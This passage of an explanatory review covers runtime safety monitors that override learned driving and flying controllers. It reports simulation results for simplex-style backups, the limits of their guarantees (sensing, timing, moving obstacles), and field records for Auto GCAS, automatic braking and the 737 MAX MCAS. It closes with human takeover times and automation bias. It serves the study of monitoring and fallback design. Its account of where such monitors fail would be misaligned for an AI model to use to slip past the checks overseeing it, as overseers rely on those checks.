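| Badly trained, alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Badly trained, with backup | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fully trained, alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained, with backup | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Conventional controller, alone | 0.73 m | 0.95 m/s |

On this track, the backup kept both learned controllers within the limit, but the protected robots were hardly faster than the backup alone and strayed further from the path. A conventional controller called regulated pure pursuit also stayed within the limit and drove nearly twice as fast. The fully trained controller did better on a gently curving track, where it rarely if ever needed the backup and averaged 0.54 m/s, compared with 0.50 m/s for the backup alone.

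Much of the speed is lost because the switching rule is cautious. After each switch, the backup kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle in earlier simulations. From about 1.2 million simulations, the researchers had estimated that the robot would never stray more than 0.68 metres once the backup could take over. It strayed 0.71 and 0.94 metres, because the random paths in those simulations did not include such sharp corners. The robot stayed within the 1-metre limit only because that limit was 0.32 metres above the estimate.

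In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that drives a simulated car using data from cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle in place, so the car drove as if the network had failed to detect the obstacle. The safety layer detects obstacles in the lidar data with a simple geometric method and applies the brakes. They ran each arrangement ten times per scenario.

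| Arrangement | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the safety layer | 0 | 1 |
| With a safety layer that knows the lanes | 0 | 7 |

The safety layer prevented every collision, but without lane markings from the network, it also stopped the car in nine runs out of ten for an obstacle that was not in its way. With lane markings, it usually released the throttle for such obstacles instead of stopping. Even then, completed trips took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, no car finished the route, because those driven by the network alone crashed and those with the safety layer stopped, which ended the run. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent a planner the location of the overlooked obstacle so that it could find a new path, and the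 car completed 29 of 39 runs.

Ten runs without a collision are enough, on their own, to rule out only collision rates above 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof. The simulation was designed to satisfy the proof's assumptions, with stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane markings.

There is less evidence from physical machines. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) added backups to neural controllers for a balancing pendulum and a small rover. When someone pushed the pendulum too hard for the network to steady it, the backup took over and did so. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the gatekeeper triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the gatekeeper limited the rover's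 speed near the walls and the rover finished the course. Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs and do not report how often either machine violated its limits with and without the backup, so the tests show that the mechanism can work on real hardware but not how reliable it is.

### Where the assumptions fail

Switching to a backup can guarantee safety only if someone knows a backup that works. A car can usually stop, and a drone may be able to hover, but a robot halfway through lifting a patient has no obvious safe state to retreat to. A poor backup can recover from only a few states, so the gatekeeper will intervene often. Several backups can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with separate systems for avoiding the ground and staying out of forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise together, the aircraft may deal with the ground first and cross the boundary.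 A proof that each backup works alone does not cover this case. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it takes longer and costs more to build.

The gatekeeper must also perceive the danger. Bansal and colleagues' lidar method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* only if its height is at least

*kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and its settings. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2 metres (invented values). At 27 metres, where the car in the braking example has to decide, the guarantee covers only obstacles at least 74 centimetres tall. An obstacle of 45 centimetres is certain to show up only within 12.5 metres. To be sure of stopping for it, the car would have to drive no faster than about 13 m/s.

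Using the network's lane markings in the safety layer adds another dependency, and safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues argue that this exception is harmless, because lane detection does not feed into obstacle detection and a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. But by their formulas, when both functions fail, a safety layer that uses lane markings is more likely to allow a dangerous command than one that doesn't. If each fault has an even chance of spreading to the next component, the chance of a dangerous command is 75 per cent without a safety layer, 50 per cent with the plain one and 62.5 per cent with the one that uses lane markings. The two functions could also fail together, because they work from the same sensor data.

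Even a correct calculation can't ensure safety if it finishes too late. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98. They ran the network and the safety functions in isolated parts of the same chip, so that the backup could take over if the network missed its deadline. A late monitor would be more serious, because no other component monitors it. To save time, they also left out the one-step prediction, the equivalent of the car's extra 2 metres. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires it, but their estimate of the recoverable region was conservative enough that leaving it out caused no problems in their experiments. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* uses less computation than the prediction would by shrinking the recoverable region by 5 centimetres, the farthest the robot can travel between checks.

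Simulation can also miss a collision. If a car travels at 20 m/s and the monitor calculates its position every 0.1 seconds, it checks points 2 metres apart, and a narrow barrier could fit between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider such sampling sufficient for most practical purposes. A strict proof needs either an extra margin around obstacles or a bound on what can happen between the points.

Other road users are the hardest to model. Bansal and colleagues' proof assumes that obstacles stand still. It also covers vehicles moving away, since they only leave the car more room, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

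One solution is for everyone to announce their plans. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) applies this to a group of aircraft following a leader whose route the designers have checked in advance. Each follower can join that route as a backup, and may adopt a new plan only if the plan keeps clear of those that all the others have committed to. The aircraft had no collisions in 100 simulated flights through a city. The safety proof assumes that every aircraft can communicate with every other without delay, that no two plan at the same moment and that planning takes negligible time. A fleet with a single operator might come close to those conditions, but human drivers do not broadcast binding plans.

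### Why a cautious policy earns no guarantee

Suppose that when the car approaches the wall, control passes from the nominal policy to a more cautious one that slows the car to 10 m/s and then holds that speed. The car still hits the wall, but later and less hard. Switching earlier would not make this policy safe, because it never brings the car to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. The policy could serve as a backup if it also had to stop the car within the clear distance ahead.

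Walters and colleagues' defensive highway cars had the same weakness, though less obviously. Nobody had identified a set of states from which defensive driving always avoids a crash, so their gatekeeper had no boundary at which to switch to it.

A backup policy that has not been proven safe can still supply individual plans that are guaranteed to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe gatekeepers that simulate the policy from the predicted next state and store the rollout if it safely reaches the terminal set. If a later simulation fails, the system follows the last stored plan. Because the guarantee covers only the stored plan, even a neural network can serve as the backup policy. On the highway, the plan would also have to remain safe however the surrounding drivers might respond.

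Without such a plan, the case for a cautious policy rests on crash statistics, but it may still be the better choice. An emergency stop is provably safe in a model that contains only stationary obstacles ahead. On a busy motorway, however, the driver behind may be unable to stop in time, and slowing down gently could cause fewer collisions. Researchers would have to compare the two in real traffic, including rear-end crashes in the count, to find out which is safer.

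## Has automatic takeover prevented accidents in real use?

Automatic takeover has almost certainly saved the lives of several fighter pilots, and cars that can brake by themselves run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars that can't. But in 2018 and 2019, a flight-control system that relied on a single faulty sensor contributed to two airliner crashes, which killed 346 people.

In all these cases the program overrode a person, and the longest field records come from such programs. Only part of this evidence carries over to a gatekeeper that overrides an automated policy. A terrain map and a recovery manoeuvre work equally well whether a person or a program was flying, which is why Hobbs and colleagues treat fighter jets as a model for autonomous systems. The size of the benefit doesn't carry over, because it depends on how often and in what way the nominal policy fails. When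 a pilot faints, the navigation equipment still works, but an automated policy may fail because of bad sensor data that the gatekeeper may also be using.

### How a fighter jet avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps pilots from flying an undamaged jet into the ground. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* explains that the system uses satellite positioning to predict the jet's path and compares it with a stored terrain map.

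The pilot is the nominal policy, and the backup policy is a single manoeuvre. The system continually recalculates the altitude at which this manoeuvre must begin to keep the jet out of a buffer zone above the terrain. If the jet reaches that altitude and the pilot has not responded to a warning, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the jet is on a safe path. The pilot does not need to act, but can override the system, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*.

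The harder a jet can pull up, the longer the system can wait before taking over. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots would lose about 2,000 feet before levelling off with a 7 g pull, and 3,500 to 4,000 feet with a 4 g pull. A system that can wait longer interrupts fewer manoeuvres that the pilot has under control.

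Shapiro lists the design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because a system that interrupts normal flying will not prevent many. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, point out that operators of light aircraft often ignore or disable terrain-warning systems that raise too many false alarms. An Air Force safety engineer whom Cremedas (2022) interviewed for *Software Saves Lives* recalls fighter pilots saying they did not like the computer flying their aeroplane. Over 18 years he saw pilots come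 to accept the system and begin asking when their own aircraft would get it.

Before the Air Force fitted the system to its fleet, testers triggered 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But test pilots choose their dives in advance, so real emergencies may be harder to recover from.

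### The rescue of May 2016

In May 2016, a student pilot training in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness when a turn at nearly 9 g drained blood from his brain. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the instructor, watching from another jet, radioed the student to recover as the student passed 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000, when a cockpit warning of "altitude, altitude" sounded at about the same height. The instructor shouted a third time at around 9,000 feet, and Auto GCAS took over at about the same moment. It levelled the wings, pulled up and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin adds that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

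The warnings were correct and early enough for an alert pilot to act on, but an unconscious pilot could not respond to them. Auto GCAS did not need a response, because it takes control unless the pilot stops it.

The time available can be even shorter. Another U.S. Air Force accident report covers the death of a Thunderbirds display pilot in April 2018. He lost consciousness about 3,500 feet above the ground while descending at 38,500 feet per minute. At that dive angle, recovery was impossible below 2,300 feet, which left less than two seconds to begin one. He started moving the controls again about a second before impact.

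### Who counts as saved?

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Earlier counts were lower. AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a save in July 2020, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An Air Force Safety Center official told Cremedas in 2022 that 15 people were alive because of the system.

The totals differ partly because the organisations disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving another fighter, the F-22. The Safety Center considers all three to be saves, but Lockheed Martin includes only one.

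| F-22 incident | What the system did | Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, 2016 | Warned a disoriented pilot, who recovered unaided | Save | Not confirmed |
| Alaska, 2020 | Recovered the jet from an inverted dive at about 600 mph | Save | Save |
| Pacific, 2021 | Recovered the jet from a dive at about 800 mph | Save | Not confirmed |

Lockheed Martin relies on a Defense Department analysis of incident reports and pilot interviews, while the Safety Center reviewed the incidents together with the F-22 programme office. The evidence is weaker for F-22s than for F-16s. The F-22 version triggers at a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, and Lockheed Martin lacked the data for its usual analysis.

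Calling a takeover a save assumes that the aircraft would have crashed without it. That assumption is well supported for the unconscious student, whose instructor was certain the student could not have woken in time, but less so for a pilot who is awake. Air Force Magazine reports that the first save came during a steep strafing attack, when the system pulled the jet up a split second before it would have hit the ground. But an alert pilot may be able to pull harder than the system's 5 g and so recover later. Scaling from the accident investigators' figures, a 5 g pull from their example dive would need about 3,000 feet, compared with 2,000 for a 7 g pull, which would give the pilot roughly another second and a half.

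Based on past accident rates, the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16. The system has already saved more than 10 lives and nearly 14 aircraft, and the Air Force is still flying the jets. The numbers are too small to tell whether the forecast was too low or whether some of the saved pilots would have recovered or ejected without help.

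### The crashes that still happened

AFRL's Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot, says Auto GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 versions that received it first. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. The field record is too small to confirm that figure. Even if the system had made 12 saves with no failures, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22 per cent.

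One fatal crash happened in an F-16 without the system. In December 2020, a pilot flying at night over Michigan became disoriented in cloud and dived into a forest. His jet had an older ground-warning function, but it relied on a radar altimeter under the fuselage, which could not measure the distance to the ground at such steep angles. Investigators concluded that the function would have given him no warning.

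Auto GCAS might have saved the pilot, but it relies on satellite positioning, and his receiver had not picked up any satellites during the flight. He had been trying to realign the navigation system shortly before the dive, so the fault that distracted him might also have made Auto GCAS less effective.

For each crash, investigators therefore need to find out whether the system was fitted, switched on and receiving good data. Counting only the crashes in which all three conditions held would measure how well the recovery works, but it would overstate the protection pilots get in practice.

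### Light aircraft cannot wait as long

Autopilots in light aircraft usually command less than 2 g, so they have to start a recovery earlier. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored two studies of NASA software that would bring automatic ground avoidance to these aircraft.

LeClair and colleagues tested one version in a real aircraft, in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. The software avoided the terrain when they recreated past accidents, and it activated unnecessarily only a few times. The flights also revealed critical flaws in the software. They suggest that a light aircraft may not need such a strong pull-up if the software can choose between several escape routes, such as turning away from a mountain instead of climbing over it.

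*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a different version in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, and found that it prevented 98.45 per cent of collisions. Many failures happened near the aircraft's minimum flying speed or in very mountainous terrain. Left-turning climbs worked slightly less often than right-turning ones (96.6 against 98.8 per cent), and the software also predicted the aircraft's path less accurately in left turns.

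The researchers then fed the software position records from more than 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in California. The software would have taken over unnecessarily at least once in 34 per cent of those flights. Most of these activations were near airports, where a normal landing looks much like an approaching collision. Pilots practising emergency landings or touching down and taking off again also triggered it. A sudden climb at such a moment could itself be dangerous.

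The flights totaled just over 3,000 hours, so nearly one flight was affected for every hour flown. Light aircraft in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, and Hook and colleagues estimate that avoiding terrain could prevent up to a quarter of them. If the Van Nuys rate held everywhere, the software would disrupt more than 300,000 flights for each fatal accident it prevented. The rate at Van Nuys is probably unusually high because many flights there are for training, but even a rate 100 times lower would mean thousands of disrupted flights for each fatal accident prevented.

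The two studies disagree less than it seems, because they used different software and the 53 planned test flights covered fewer everyday flying situations than the 8,000 ordinary flights. The larger study is better evidence about false activations, though the software never controlled those aircraft and errors in the recorded altitudes caused some of the activations.

### Cars that brake by themselves

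Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect an obstacle ahead. It normally warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does too little. Millions of cars have it, so researchers can compare crash rates for cars with and without it instead of judging whether it prevented a crash in individual cases.

A January 2025 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which US carmakers share data with the road-safety regulator, matched police crash reports with records of each car's equipment. Cars with automatic braking were 49 per cent less likely to run into the vehicle ahead than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46 per cent for 2015–2017 models to 52 per cent for 2021–2023 models. It was only 9 per cent for frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles.

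Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, found in 2022 that cars with automatic braking systems designed to detect pedestrians had about 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. But she found no evidence that the systems helped on unlit roads at night or when the car was turning.

Automatic braking can also cause crashes from behind. In a 2017 study, Cicchino compared cars that had an optional system combining warning and automatic braking with cars of the same models that did not. The system raised the rate at which other vehicles struck the cars from behind by 20 per cent, but it halved the rate at which the cars struck the vehicle ahead, so the net effect was still clearly positive.

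That side effect can also make automatic braking look more effective than it is. Researchers often don't know how far each car has driven, so they may use crashes in which a car was hit from behind as a measure of how much it was on the road. Suppose cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and are hit from behind 100 times. Over the same distance, equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead 60 times and are hit from behind 120 times. The ratio of front crashes to rear crashes falls from 1 to 0.5, which looks like a 50 per cent reduction, but front crashes have fallen by only 40 per cent.

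Some systems also brake when nothing is there. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of needless emergency braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. Complaints are not a reliable measure of how often this happens, because many drivers never report a false alarm and some may mistake justified braking for one. Crash statistics include collisions caused by false braking, but not frights or near misses.

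### When automatic authority caused the crash

Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to its 737 MAX airliner because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled when the nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

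On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false high reading on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots trimmed it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

Pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of cut-out switches, and a crew had done so on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed that crews would recognise the problem within seconds. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. MCAS activated again after electric power to the tail was restored.

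MCAS could also override the pilot, though it is not a direct counterpart of Auto GCAS because it was not meant to prevent an imminent collision. It would have failed the "do no harm" requirement. It had no second sensor to expose a false reading, and it could keep activating until the pilots no longer had enough control to recover. A mistaken activation also pushed the aircraft towards the ground, whereas a mistaken Auto GCAS recovery normally takes the jet away from it.

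Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can now activate only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. LeClair and colleagues propose a similar limit for light aircraft, where the autopilot would restrict the ground-avoidance software to normal manoeuvres even if that software failed. But they warn that a fault could become catastrophic if the pilot did not step in.

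### What field records can prove

The benefit is clearest where the hazard is easy to define and predict. Terrain is fixed, and an F-16 pilot almost never intends to fly into it. Cars ahead are harder to predict than terrain but easier than pedestrians, and crashes have fallen most for terrain, less for cars ahead and least for pedestrians. A strong, reliable recovery also keeps false activations rare, so each activation is better evidence that a crash was close.

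Comparing accidents before and after a system arrives is weaker evidence, because other things change too. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Viola (2026) credited terrain displays with cutting the rate of fatal terrain crashes in light aircraft by about 80 per cent. Those displays inform the pilot but never take control. If automatic recovery had arrived in the same years, a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated its effect by including some of that fall.

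Raw accident counts can also mislead because they don't account for flying time. Auto GCAS was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on accident data that did not include flying hours. Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician, began reviewing the case in 2003 and added the flying hours. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, and his results helped revive the programme.

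A comparison between equipped and unequipped aircraft in the same years would be more convincing. About two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had Auto GCAS when Popular Science reported on it, so such a comparison was possible. It would have to account for differences in missions, pilots and flying hours. The fighter record has better evidence about individual rescues, but the car studies better support a causal claim about crash rates because they come closer to this design and have far larger samples.

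Some systems have hardly any record of real use. Garmin's Autoland can land a light aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. It succeeded, which shows that the system can work, but one case is very little evidence of how often it would.

After a gatekeeper takes over from an automated driving or flying policy, investigators can load the recorded state into a simulator and run the same policy many times without the gatekeeper to estimate how often it would have crashed. The estimate would be only as good as the simulator. Investigators cannot put a human pilot back in the same dive with Auto GCAS switched off, so they have to judge whether that pilot would have crashed.

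## How well do people take over at short notice?

In experiments, drivers take an average of 2.7 seconds to respond when an automated car alerts them to take control. At 120 km/h, the car travels about 90 metres in that time. Some drivers need much longer, and those who respond quickly often handle the car roughly. Remote operators of driverless taxis usually don't have to respond so quickly, because the car has already stopped, but some have still driven the cars into objects.

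### From the request to the first action

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat watches a film. The car reaches a situation it cannot handle and sounds an alarm. The driver has to notice the alarm, look up from the film and put their hands and feet back on the controls. They also have to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and what triggered the alarm before they can make a sensible choice between braking and changing lanes, and carry it out.

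*Takeover time* is how long a person needs to resume control after a request. The *time budget* is how long they have before it is too late. Researchers differ on what counts as resuming control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and counted the time until the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Other researchers measure the time until the driver's hands touch the wheel, although the driver may still not know what is ahead at that point. This happens sooner than the first deliberate input and varies little between situations, perhaps because it is closer to a reflex.

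Neither measure shows how well the person drives after taking over. To judge that, researchers record things like sudden braking, swerving and how close the car comes to a collision, but they have no agreed standard. Some treat a large gap to the car in front as a sign of a good takeover. Others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and, on a busy road, may cause a rear-end crash.

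### How long drivers take

The 2.7-second average comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), who combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The mean times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that required their eyes. They responded faster in urgent situations and when the request to take over included a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

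These are averages for groups, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers may have been much slower and that collisions come from the extremes of the distribution. Takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. If they follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for such data, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, one driver in 20 needs more than 5.2 seconds and one in 100 needs more than 7. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, so in this example one driver in 100 would not have begun to steer or brake when the time ran out.

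Researchers disagree about some of the causes of slow takeovers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers took over in 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic, presumably because heavy traffic gave them more to take in. A later meta-analysis of 51 studies, however, found shorter times in heavier traffic. It also associated urgent requests with longer times, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found shorter ones. Experiments differ in many ways, including the road, the alarm and what the driver was doing beforehand, so someone comparing studies can easily attribute to traffic an effect that something else caused.

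Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, where participants know that they are in an experiment and that a crash cannot hurt them. In *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025) had their 30 volunteers practise taking over several times before each drive. Practice is reasonable preparation for an experiment, but it also tells people what to expect, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. An owner who has to take over only twice a year will be less prepared.

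Liang and colleagues calculated that drivers of real test cars took over in an average of only 1.1 seconds, based on 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But these drivers are usually trained employees whose job is to watch the road, so they may be faster than both simulator volunteers and ordinary owners.

### Why more time makes drivers slower but safer

Drivers with a longer time budget often respond later. The table shows results from three of the experiments in the review by Liang and colleagues, one at each speed. The last column is the time budget minus the mean takeover time.

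| Speed | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left to avoid the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| 120 km/h | 7 s | 2.9 s | 4.1 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 s | 2.3 s | 1.7 s |
| 110 km/h | 8 s | 2.8 s | 5.2 s |
| 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 60 km/h | 7 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 15 s | 3.1 s | 11.9 s |

At 120 km/h, drivers given two more seconds to take over acted 0.8 seconds later and still had 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. The extra time lets them check their mirrors and decide what to do, whereas a driver under pressure may brake or swerve before looking. In two other experiments in the review, however, drivers given more time took over about as quickly on average, or slightly faster.

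This helps to explain two results that seem to conflict. The meta-analysis of 51 studies linked shorter takeover times to harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. But *Identifying factors affecting driver takeover time and crash risk* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found in a simulator experiment that longer takeover times went with a higher crash risk. These results can both be true because a slow driver has less time left to avoid the hazard when the time budget is fixed, while drivers given a longer budget can respond later and still have more time left. Wang and colleagues also found that crash risk fell as the warning came earlier, and rose with speed, traffic and watching videos or playing games.

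A gatekeeper that judged its handovers by reaction time alone would therefore favour short budgets, which produce fast responses and bad driving.

In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds and exceed the takeover time by 6 seconds on average. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a similar buffer. They also argue that a budget that is much too long makes outcomes worse, because the handover becomes inefficient and drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. They have not fitted this relationship to data, though, and they attribute the decline mainly to inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver. They expect safety to stop improving but not to fall sharply. In one study, older drivers preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one.

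### How far ahead the monitor would have to look

A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 69 metres to stop from 120 km/h, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at full speed. If a program applies the brakes, the monitor has to foresee the danger at least that far ahead. If a person does it, the takeover time comes on top:

| Who brakes | Shortest forecast horizon | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 2.1 s | 69 m |
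| Person who takes 2.7 s | 4.8 s | 160 m |
| Person who takes 7 s | 9.1 s | 303 m |

These figures leave no time for the monitor's own computation, and they assume that the person brakes perfectly.

Drivers react slowly, so a monitor that has to warn them in time must forecast further ahead than one that only has to trigger the brakes. Forecast errors compound over time, so the monitor that warns drivers will raise more false alarms or miss more dangers.

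This delay does not matter for some handovers, because they can be planned without forecasting the traffic. A car that can drive itself only on motorways can use its map to alert the driver a minute in advance, when its exit is still two kilometres away. But if a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, the average driver would travel about 90 metres before acting, so the car has to respond by itself, as cars with automatic emergency braking already do.

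The car can also gain time by slowing down while it waits. If it is travelling at 120 km/h and is 233 metres from an obstacle, the driver has 7 seconds to respond. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, the driver has 10 seconds, and even if they do nothing, the car reaches the obstacle at 48 km/h. A cautious policy that runs during the handover therefore helps as much as a response three seconds faster, and it works for every driver, but it increases the risk of being hit from behind.

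### Why watching is hard

The drivers in these experiments could ignore the road until the car alerted them to take over. Other arrangements require a person to watch the whole time and step in without an alert. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are poorly suited to this job. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise the machine and handle whatever the designers could not automate.

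Bainbridge cited research on *vigilance* which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade without practice, yet people usually get control when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. Better automation makes this worse because it gives them fewer chances to practise. If a car needs help once every 10,000 kilometres, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year will take over about three times in two years.

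Later studies suggest that some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true of drivers, those who rarely take over may still steer competently but be slower to understand the situation, which a reaction-time test would not reveal.

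A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that doctors in Poland lost some of their skill at detecting growths during colonoscopies after they began using AI to help. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they started using it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

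People who do pay attention may still trust the machine too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for it. This can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, as the radiologists who read mammograms with faulty AI advice did, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. A gatekeeper can make the second error more likely. If it catches nine dangers out of ten, a driver may come to assume there is no danger without an alarm, and be looking elsewhere when it misses the tenth.

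### What helps drivers respond

Adding a second kind of alert is a simple way to help drivers respond faster. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers watching a video took 2.4 seconds to respond to a visual request and 1.9 seconds when the seat or another surface also vibrated. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 18 metres in the time saved. Adding a sound as well did not make responses any faster.

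How drivers switch off the automation also affects how well they take over. Karimi and colleagues had drivers travel at 110 km/h and gave them 5 seconds' warning of two crashed vehicles on a bend. Some drivers had to take over by using the pedals, some by turning the wheel and some by pressing a button. Those using the pedals generally took over faster and more safely, while those using the button came closest to a collision. This makes sense because braking switches off the automation and begins to deal with the danger, whereas pressing a button only switches off the automation. But only ten drivers tested each method in the emergency, and all were between 23 and 38 years old.

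Cameras can check whether the driver is looking at the road, and a gatekeeper could use this to estimate how early it must ask the driver to take over. Liang and colleagues describe visual attention as a strong predictor of takeover delay, but they rate the evidence as still emerging. Poor light or a blocked view of the face can also make the camera fail. Once a hazard has appeared, knowing that the driver is slow does not give the driver more time. If the camera shows that the driver is asleep, the car would do better to slow down and stop than to rely on a request, because the driver may not respond, just as the fighter pilot who fainted over Arizona did not respond to correct warnings.

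Staged warnings start mild and grow stronger if the driver does not react. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles on real roads with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. As the drivers got used to the reminders, they responded in time to prevent most from escalating. But they also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of a reminder, and let go again sooner once it had stopped. They had learned to satisfy the system without necessarily watching the road, which is particularly easy when a system measures attention only by movements of the wheel.

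### Remote staff who advise

Companies that run driverless taxis and lorries also use human supervisors, but they work in an office, sometimes in another country. At most companies, they cannot drive the vehicle. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's remote staff give its driverless lorries information or advice, which a lorry follows only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway. Zoox and May Mobility describe similar arrangements.

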